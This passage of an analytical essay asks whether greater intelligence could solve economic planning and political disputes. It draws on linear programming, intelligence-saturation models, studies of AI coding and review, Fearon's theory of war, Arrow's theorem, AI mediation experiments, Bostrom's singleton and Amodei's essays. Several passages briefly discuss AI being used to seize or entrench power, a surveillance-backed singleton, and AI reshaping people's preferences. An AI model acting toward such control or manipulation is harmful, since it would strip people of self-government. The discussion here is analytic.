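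Shalizi's own figure for 12 billion goods is only about a thousand years, because he starts from what software could already do. In 2012, commercial packages on a desktop computer solved problems with 12 million variables in a few minutes. He generously rounds this down to one second, then multiplies by 30 billion. The formula can greatly overstate the work a real problem takes. For 12 million variables it gives 6 × 10²⁴ steps, but a desktop doing 10¹¹ steps a second completes only about 2 × 10¹³ in three minutes, hundreds of billions of times fewer. The formula is an upper bound for the hardest cases. In most practical problems, each quantity directly affects only a few others. Baking bread, for example, doesn't require ball bearings as an ingredient. Shalizi considers whether planners could use this to split the economy into separate problems, but objects that every industry competes for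 the same workers.

Better methods can save far more time than faster machines. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method for linear programming whose number of steps grows roughly as n^2.37. For 12 billion goods that is about 8 × 10²³ steps, which would take nine days instead of 6 billion years. Nobody could run it at that size today, because it relies on ways of multiplying matrices that are faster only when the matrices are too big for any existing computer. But it shows how much one mathematical idea can change such an estimate, and AI is now good at finding mathematical ideas.

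Markets also do some of this calculating. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that people trading in pairs can approach a balanced set of prices in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of goods. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, this would take about two and a half minutes for 12 billion goods. The resulting prices depend on who trades with whom first, so they need not be the ones a planner would choose.

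Fixed costs are a harder problem for planners. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much empty as full, and planners can't schedule half a flight, so linear programming no longer applies. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Airlines still schedule their fleets well enough with approximate methods, and a superintelligence would presumably have better ones. The difficulty of the calculation is the objection to planning that greater intelligence is most likely to overcome.

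### What faster computing leaves unsolved

A planner who could calculate perfectly would still need the right numbers. Computers now record many facts that Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know, such as every sale in a shop or how full each cargo ship is. But some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. A family may not know whether it would give up a holiday for a bigger kitchen until a builder quotes a price. Shalizi therefore thinks any economy needs feedback from what people actually buy, and says both Hayek and Lange understood this. He knows of no alternative that would provide this feedback as well as the market does.

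A superintelligent planner would also have to predict other AIs. If every firm and household had an AI as capable as the planner, their plans would be as hard to predict as the planner's own.

These difficulties don't rule out planning on a large scale. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at the earth through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, in America as well as in the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations where managers tell them what to do. According to Shalizi, planning works inside a firm because the firm can judge its plans by the money they make. He expects the planned areas to grow as computers improve.

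Factory managers may also know what a planner needs to know and have good reasons to hide it. A Soviet manager who admitted that his plant could make more would usually get a higher target the next year. Shalizi says that there is no good mathematical way of dealing with people who lie to the planners. Targets can also reward poor quality. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, says that a factory judged by the number of its products does better to make ten million defective ones than slightly fewer excellent ones. The reviewer adds that the novel presents poor allocation as a bigger problem than bad incentives, which is more favorable to premise 1.

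A cleverer planner could design better rules, but only up to a point. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them. If either might value it more, no voluntary and self-financing set of rules can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values it more. When each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, even the best possible rules lose about 16 per cent of the gains from trade, because each side can gain by misstating its value. The theorem applies to any planner, however intelligent, that has to rely on what people tell it. A superintelligence that could work out people's values from other evidence would escape the limit, but it would have to watch them very closely.

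Kantorovich's method also needs something to maximise, so he fixed the proportions of the goods, say three nappies to every towel, and asked for as many sets as possible. No computer can find the best plan until somebody has chosen the proportions, and who should decide an economy's aims is a political question. Markets set the proportions by how much people can pay, which Shalizi condemns because it ranks the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor.

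Economists' standard advice to a government that has chosen its aims is to redistribute money and let markets allocate goods. Under certain conditions, the second welfare theorem guarantees that this can achieve any efficient outcome. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) points out that the theorem takes people's preferences as given. An advanced AI might be able to change what people want, and with it the standard for judging the outcome, so greater intelligence could make this approach less reliable.

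### Why the returns to intelligence might level off

Good planning makes better use of what an economy already has. Singularitarians usually hope for much more than that, with output growing many times over as machines become more intelligent. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, an AI researcher and an economist, built a model to show when this would happen. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. A restaurant, for example, needs both a cook and a recipe. Their formula for output Y is

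Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1 − τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is physical input, I is intelligence, and τ is the weight on the physical part. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

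Suppose the weights are equal and physical input stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to 2I/(1 + I). Its value approaches 2 as intelligence increases but never reaches it. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and there is no ceiling. The table also includes the values that Kording and Marinescu use in their main simulation, an elasticity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2 on the physical part.

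| Intelligence | Output, elasticity 0.5, equal weights | Output, elasticity 0.6, physical weight 0.2 | Output, elasticity 2, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.7 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | 11.2 | No limit |

Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off "intelligence saturation". In the first column of results, raising intelligence from 10 units to 100 adds only 0.16 to output. With intelligence at 100, doubling the physical input would nearly double output, from 1.98 to 3.92. Anyone who holds the middle version of the claim, that intelligence is the best single means of solving most problems, would then be wrong about where to invest next.

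Their own values allow much more growth before output levels off. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would take about 80 years to reach a ceiling of 11.2. The first tenfold increase in intelligence raises output about as much as it does in the last column, where there is no ceiling. The weight of 0.2 is illustrative, so 11.2 is not a forecast, but the effects of AI can be large even if output eventually saturates.

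Kording and Marinescu offer several kinds of evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. Among the top 3 per cent of earners in one study, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. A study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their IQs were too low. Research productivity is falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, so each advance takes more researchers than the last. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth in its best years, although computing power was growing exponentially. In late 2024, Americans who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4 per cent of their working time, which averaged 1.4 per cent across all workers.

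Much of this has other explanations. Pay at the top depends on luck and connections as well as ability, and the gifted children's study may be better evidence about IQ tests than about intelligence. If research is slowing because the remaining problems are harder, greater intelligence might speed it up. The time savings come from the chatbots of 2024, before AI agents were writing most of the code at some companies. The elasticity is also uncertain, because nobody has measured it for intelligence and physical input. Kording and Marinescu instead borrow a figure for machines and workers in American manufacturing.

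### Whether intelligence can supply the physical part

The ceiling holds only while physical input stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu think treating it as fixed is a fair approximation because physical things improve much more slowly than AI. By their figures, the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. The average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000, and the decline is slowing. Capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024. If intelligence were already abundant and physical input grew at that rate, output would double about every 21 years.

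People who expect explosive growth can reply that intelligence will change both the elasticity and the amount of physical input. It can find substitutes for physical things, as when a video call replaces a flight. It can also design cheaper robots, which could build factories that make more robots. If such a system could copy itself completely every year, physical input would double every year, and output could keep pace even with an elasticity of 0.5. This is premise 4 in economic terms. The slow fall in robot prices counts against it, but people designed those robots, so the trend is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could design.

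Some physical inputs would remain scarce in any case. Robots could build more flats, but they couldn't add land to the centre of Paris.

Kording and Marinescu also find that changes that raise output may lower wages. In their main simulation, the amount of AI stays fixed while it takes over more and more intelligence tasks. Wages first rise, because the remaining workers produce more, and then fall as people crowd into physical jobs. Making physical and intelligence inputs easier to substitute increases output but worsens the later fall in wages. If the amount of AI doubles every six months during the changeover, wages rise throughout and then level off. An economy could thus produce far more and still leave many workers poorer for a time, depending on how quickly AI grows and who owns it.

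### A ceiling on research that people still partly do

Research could loosen these limits by improving the technology that physical work depends on. But research consists of many tasks too, and some of them may stay human for a while. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how much this matters for research on AI itself. Suppose that AI can do a share α of the tasks and that L human researchers do the rest. Then, however much computing power the AI has, research output cannot exceed

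L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is zero, each task is indispensable and the scarcest one sets the pace. When AI takes over half the tasks, the researchers can move to the other half, which doubles the number of people on each. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, a value that other models of automation use. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the researchers could do without AI.

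| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ is 0 | Ceiling if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 134,000 |

At 50 per cent, the ceiling matters a great deal, because an AI workforce equal to a hundred times the human one would multiply research output by only 5.5. At 99 per cent, something else would probably limit research first, unless the tasks can hardly substitute for one another. Research output also cannot exceed the combined labour of people and machines, so a high ceiling helps only if there is enough AI labour to approach it.

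The ceiling also rises quickly as AI improves. Tadepalli uses the evaluator METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR found that this length had doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that with each doubling, AI becomes able to do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. With σ at 0.61, each doubling raises the ceiling about tenfold. The estimate assumes that the hard tasks are the long ones, which may not be true of a task such as choosing a promising question.

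Tadepalli then asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. It could if AI took over human tasks quickly enough and its running costs fell quickly enough. The central estimates meet both conditions, but only narrowly for running costs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model omits the computing power that experiments require, which could slow research, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could speed it up.

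### Writing code and releasing software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has changed programming more than most other work and programmers keep records of every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

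| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by up to 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to check the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which makes the two strong complements. In their model, if a stage depends equally on both and human effort stays fixed, an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26 per cent.

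These estimates do not come from a randomised experiment, and people often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, also made 23 per cent more commits. The gain with AI agents was far larger, so this timing can account for only part of it. Lines of code are a poor measure of output because AI tends to write long programs.

Users have gained even less than the number of releases suggests. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A larger share of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Many may be bad, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where finding an audience is less of a problem.

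A company can also reorganise its work to remove a bottleneck. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests its reviewers accepted. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, and they think the rest of the rise could have other causes. The code changes were also larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

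Reviewing all this code became a problem. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to AI for much of the reviewing. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and AI tools reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes, but developers didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes later.

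This supports the bottleneck theory, because human attention became scarce as soon as code became plentiful. It also supports premise 4, because AI then supplied some of the missing attention. It is hard to tell how good a substitute it was, since developers may not notice a poor design for years. Other programmers report similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

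### Decades or years

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such bottlenecks to slow AI's effect on the whole economy. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limit. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes could kill people. Several of the obstacles they describe are also among Amodei's limiting factors, but he expects intelligence to overcome them much sooner.

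Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is already spreading faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, because doctors and lawyers can use a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also think that AI, unlike an electric motor, could help to design its successor. If a few laboratories use it to build much better AI, they argue, AI could transform the world before most businesses have adopted it.

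The company that He and colleagues studied offers evidence for both sides. It doubled its chosen measure of output in ten months, which is very fast by the standards of electrification, but it was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools. AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in code projects begun since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones. The older projects resemble factories built for steam, whereas firms that start with AI won't have to rebuild anything, so the whole economy could change faster than its established companies do. New firms could bring about this change most easily in businesses such as software, where they need little more than computers. It would be much harder in medicine or electricity supply, where they also need licences, buildings and years of construction.

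## Political problems: ignorance and conflicts of interest

A government may refuse a licence for reasons that have nothing to do with ignorance, such as wanting to protect taxi drivers from robot taxis or villagers from a reservoir. A defender of premise 1 has to show that such disputes are really about missing information. To apply the full-information test to politics, we can ask which disputes would remain if voters, ministers and generals all knew everything relevant.

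### Disputes that more knowledge could settle

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the informational view strong support in 1785. Suppose a vote has a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and each of 101 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. The majority will then be right about 98 per cent of the time. With a chance of 55 per cent each, the majority would be right only about 84 per cent of the time, so a small improvement in what voters know can greatly improve what they decide. (If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the same arithmetic makes the majority almost always wrong.)

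The voters also have to judge independently. If all 101 follow the recommendation of the same AI adviser, which is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 90 per cent of the time. Each voter knows more than before, but the group does worse. An honest adviser that was hardly ever wrong would solve this problem.

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners cannot knowingly disagree about a fact. His proof assumes that two people start with the same probabilities for everything and then learn different things. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal. Suppose a minister puts the chance that a dam will fail at 5 per cent and an equally rational engineer puts it at 40. Each should wonder what the other has seen, and if they keep exchanging revised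 estimates, they will reach the same figure. Scott Aaronson later showed that to come within ε of each other with high probability, they need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows.

Real people start with different assumptions and often doubt each other's honesty. Even for ideal reasoners, Aumann's theorem covers only beliefs. The minister and the engineer might agree that the dam would light a million homes and has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but still disagree about whether to build it if the engineer's family lives downstream.

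The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why countries go to war when fighting destroys things they could have shared. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. A can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 30, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

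One of Fearon's explanations for war is that governments misjudge the odds. If country A's generals think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, A will demand at least 70 per cent of what is in dispute. If country B's generals put A's chance at 40 per cent, B will concede at most 50 per cent. No division satisfies both, so they fight. This reason for war would disappear if both governments knew the true odds, but they can't simply tell each other, because each gains by seeming stronger than it is. A government could prove its strength by revealing a secret weapon, but might lose the weapon's advantage by doing so. Greater intelligence would help governments both to detect bluffs and to bluff.

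Corruption can depend on ignorance too. In the mid-1990s, Ugandan officials kept most of the money that the central government sent to schools. Newspapers then began printing the amounts due, so that parents and head teachers could check. The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that the missing share fell from about 80 per cent in 1995 to less than 20 per cent in 2001. Other reforms happened in the same years, so the newspapers may not explain the whole fall. Publication helped because parents, unlike the officials, hadn't known where the money was going, and because they could complain effectively once they did.

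### Disputes that would remain

Suppose three people have to divide 100 by majority vote. Someone proposes 34, 33 and 33. The second and third can outvote the first and take 50 each. The first can then offer the third 60 and keep 40, which both prefer to what they had. But the second, who now has nothing, can offer the first an equal split, and so on. Any division can be outvoted, because somebody always has a share that the other two could take and divide between them. This is true even if all three know everything about each other and about the theory of voting.

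A rule can stop the cycle. In 1989 the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn analysed a procedure in which a person picked at random makes a proposal, and the group either accepts it or draws again. If all three are patient, the proposer keeps about 67, gives 33 to one of the others, and leaves the third with nothing. The procedure produces a decision, but each person would have a good reason to fight for the power to choose the proposer.

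A defender of premise 4 can reply that greater intelligence will make the total larger. People might care less about their shares of 10,000 than about their shares of 100, especially if even the smallest share is enough to live on. This is a good reply about food and medicine, but it helps less when the parties want something nobody can produce more of, such as the presidency or control of a holy site.

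Majority preferences can also form a cycle when no money is at stake. Suppose three parties of equal size rank a hospital, a railway and a tax cut.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Hospital | Railway | Tax cut |
| Green | Railway | Tax cut | Hospital |
| Blue | Tax cut | Hospital | Railway |

Suppose three parties must choose between a hospital, a railway and a tax cut. Two of them prefer the hospital to the railway, two prefer the railway to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. Condorcet knew of such cycles, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. He considered methods for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, where people may rank the options in any order.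 He required that the group ranking always be consistent, that the group prefer one option to another if everyone does, that its ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two, and that no single person dictate the result. He proved that no method meets all these conditions.

Arrow assumed that whoever counts the votes knows every voter's complete ranking, so better information about rankings cannot help. Information about how strongly people feel might help, because his theorem leaves it out. An AI that knew the Blue party hardly cared about the railway could take that into account. But people who know that strong feelings count have a reason to exaggerate them, and somebody must still decide how to compare one person's disappointment with another's. Cycles cannot arise if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite.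 Discussion sometimes helps people see a question this way, but it cannot help three people dividing a fixed sum to do so.

Fearon's other main explanation for war also applies when both sides have full information. In what he calls a commitment problem, both sides can see a deal that is better than war, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. Suppose the disputed territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and whoever wins a war keeps it for both years. A rising country has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 90 per cent chance next year. War again costs each side 10.

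If the declining country attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 this year. Next year its rival could expect 80 from fighting and would leave it no more than 20. Waiting would therefore bring it at most 120, so it attacks now. Both governments know all these numbers and know that a peaceful division of 140 to the declining country and 60 to the rising one would leave each of them 10 better off than war. But the declining country would have to receive 40 of its share next year, when its rival would gain by taking it back, and they have no way to make the rising country keep its promise.

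### Wicked problems

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that most questions of public policy are "wicked problems". A chemist can test whether she has identified a compound, but a city government has no test for whether it has solved poverty. Officials who think poverty is a lack of income may pay benefits, while those who think it is a lack of skills may build colleges. Each description of the problem favours a particular remedy, so people who disagree about the remedy will disagree about the description. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a project such as a motorway changes the lives of the people around it and is very hard to undo.

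Some writers conclude that people need help from something cleverer than themselves. The cognitive scientist Michelucci (2016), in *Human Computation and Convergence*, counts climate change, pandemics and geopolitical conflict as wicked problems and says they require "an intellectual faculty more advanced than human intelligence". He wants better predictive models of the world and the ability to turn them into lasting solutions. He doubts that superintelligent machines will arrive soon enough, and prefers networks that combine the strengths of people and computers. He hopes these networks may eventually merge into a single predictive organism that can keep the planet stable.

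Better predictions would help with part of the difficulty. Michelucci rightly says that a measure that helps an ecosystem may harm financial markets, and a good model could predict this. But the prediction alone would not settle how much harm is acceptable. Most of his successful examples have an agreed test. In one, 30,000 volunteers searched microscope images for dust grains from a comet's tail, and in another, players of an online game looked for the best way to fold a protein.

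Michelucci's most political example is Trapster, a phone app that drivers used to warn each other of police speed traps. The drivers wanted to avoid fines, the police wanted slower traffic, and he says the app made drivers keep to the limit more often. Sharing information served both aims, but the two groups could still have disagreed about what the speed limit should be.

### AI mediators and the search for bargains

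Intelligence is most likely to help in disputes where the parties have missed a possible bargain. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested whether AI can find such bargains. They asked 164 people to play an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey, while an AI played the angry buyer. The two argued about a refund, the bad reviews they had written of each other, and who should apologise. Some had no mediator, some had an AI mediator, and others had a human mediator, drawn from 50 people with no professional mediation experience.

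Each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered. On average, sellers gave about 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed. The buyer gave 57 to the refund and 14 to keeping the review up. If the buyer gets the refund and removes the review, the two together gain 87 points on these issues. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, they gain only 53. The trade raises the total because the refund matters more to the buyer and the review matters more to the seller. If both cared only about the refund, and equally, they would be dividing a fixed sum.

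The AI mediators suggested more trade-offs than the human ones and were significantly better at reducing negative emotion. They may also have achieved larger joint gains where good trades were available, but the evidence for this was weaker, at the edge of statistical significance. Both kinds of mediator could see the parties' points, information that negotiators usually hide. A diplomat would first have to find out what each government really cared about.

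The best-known experiments on political disagreement used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticised the most popular one, and the machine revised it.

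It works by simulating an election, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* One language model writes perhaps 32 candidate statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks the winner. Arrow's theorem applies to this rule too, so the designers had to choose which of its conditions to give up. For an earlier system, some of the same researchers had compared formulas that ranged from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member, and choosing between such formulas is a political decision.

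In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a group member who had trained as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing popular ones. People preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Revisions were more popular than first drafts, and they gave minority views somewhat more weight than the minority's share of the group.

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether opinions converged, by subtracting the percentage of the group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. This gap grew by about eight points on average, as if one person in 25 had moved to the larger side. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so mediation did more than pass on information. Opinions converged similarly in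 rounds where people preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that any good mediator might have this effect.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They found some evidence that participants' views moved in a common direction on five of nine questions, most strongly on prisons and asylum.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
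|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinion did not change on Brexit, where many people had taken sides years before. Participants were also only endorsing statements, and nobody had to pay a tax or accept a prison next door as a result. It is easier to agree on a statement than on who will bear such burdens.

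Giving each voter a well-informed adviser may not bring voters together. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, three-quarters of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. They compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the same proposals in small groups. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy with an AI said it had changed their views. Their average views tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls, which suggests that the models were informing people and not just manipulating them.

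The effect on party divisions was different. On a 0-to-10 scale, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. After the AI conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps people move closer together when they meet opponents and have to answer them, which a private conversation with a machine doesn't require. The design of the conversation may matter too. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, a 2026 experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a language model, found the reduction its title describes.

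An AI could in principle talk to every voter in a country, which no human mediator could do. Tessler and colleagues recall that Americans spent 20 years consulting on fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules were widely praised, but a machine that could gather and summarise opinions in seconds might have shortened the process. However, *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how many can take part. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but a person who hasn't heard the arguments may see no reason to accept a compromise her representative has made.

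*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. Some critics also object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the researcher Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to have this goal, and others fear that such technical fixes take the politics out of political questions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement fairly, and that people may endorse it for that reason.

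### Making promises enforceable

A mediator can suggest the division of 140 and 60 that would prevent Fearon's war but cannot make the rising country keep to it next year, whereas a stronger power could. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code might qualify if enough people followed it and rewarded others for doing the same.

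According to Bostrom, any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as stopping arms races or preventing a race to seize resources in space. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one. A superintelligent singleton might be barely noticeable, enforcing only a few background rules while people ran their own affairs.

This is a serious answer to the commitment problem, but it relies on power. A world government with enough soldiers could have enforced the division of 140 and 60 even if it were unintelligent, and a highly intelligent adviser with no soldiers could not have. Bostrom also warns that if a singleton turned bad, a whole civilisation would turn bad with it. A badly run country today may lose people to its neighbours, learn from their success or be invaded, but a singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance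 a bad one might last for ever. Countries would therefore have a strong reason to fight, before a singleton existed, over who would control it.

Intelligence could also make promises more credible without a world ruler. Game theorists have shown that two computer programs can cooperate safely in a single encounter if each can read the other's code before acting, because each can see that the other will cooperate only if it does. Governments could in principle let such programs carry out a treaty. Each government would have to be sure that the code it had inspected was the code that would run, and that the other side's army would obey it. Better inspection technology could make this easier.

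Courts already enforce promises within countries, and some lawyers expect AI to make their decisions predictable. In 2016 the law professor Benjamin Alarie proposed a "legal singularity", a future in which better data and AI remove nearly all uncertainty about what the law requires. Lawsuits resemble wars as Fearon describes them. If someone sues for 100, a trial would cost each side 10, and both know the claim has a 60 per cent chance of success, then any settlement between 50 and 70 is better for both than a trial. Predictable courts would therefore prevent many trials that arise from different guesses about the result. But a landlord and a tenant who could both predict every ruling might still want different rent laws, and a parliament could know the present law perfectly without knowing how to change it.

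Amodei hopes that AI could make courts fairer as well. Judges have to interpret legal phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and their interpretations may be biased. He calls AI the first technology that can make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way, and suggests using it alongside judges instead of replacing them. A machine could repeat the same unfair judgement in every case, so he also wants researchers to look inside such systems for hidden bias, which might be easier to find there than in a judge's mind.

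### Who would control the intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to improve health but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace and democracy in the same way. Both sides in a war can use AI against each other, whereas bacteria can't use it to resist a new drug. If anything, he worries that AI will help dictators by making surveillance and propaganda more effective.

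He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, partly by limiting their rivals' access to advanced chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims. If this worked, it might bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Soviet collapse when democracy seemed to have won. He also hoped that AI would help dissidents organise, citizens find common ground, and governments deliver the services they owe people. He called these ideas somewhat vague and perhaps utopian.

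By Fearon's reasoning, the plan could provoke a war, because a country that expects to become permanently weaker has a reason to attack while it still can. Amodei's offer to share the benefits is meant to give rivals something better than war, but they would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing once it no longer needed their cooperation.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei keeps the coalition but says much more about how its own members might abuse AI. He fears that whoever controls AI could seize power with autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse the worst orders when machines might not. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies.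 He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him as the head of one.

Amodei would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution, because they might let a handful of people command an army without anyone else's cooperation. He also fears the political power of great wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American output in his day, and Amodei says that the richest person's share has already passed that. Governments have to listen to their citizens partly because the economy needs citizens' work, and citizens could lose this influence if AI did the work instead.

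In 2024 he suggested that AI might favour democracy everywhere once democracies controlled the most powerful systems. In 2026 he also considers a world in which several great powers have equally good AI, none can conquer the others, and each represses its own population. He still thinks people can overcome the dangers if they act decisively. His remedies include export controls, new civil liberties laws, international taboos and close scrutiny of AI companies. Intelligence alone would not achieve any of these, because people would have to agree to them and enforce them.

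Some critics think he treats political choices as facts of nature. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he relies on technology to repair the harm technology does, and that he describes the commercial race as an outside force when leaders like him choose to take part in it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, accepts the risks he describes but treats the free-market and nationalist beliefs of the people building AI as a greater danger. He would presumably reply to the first criticism of the race that if one company stopped, the others would carry on. That may be true, but it describes another commitment problem, which the companies could escape only through an enforced agreement.

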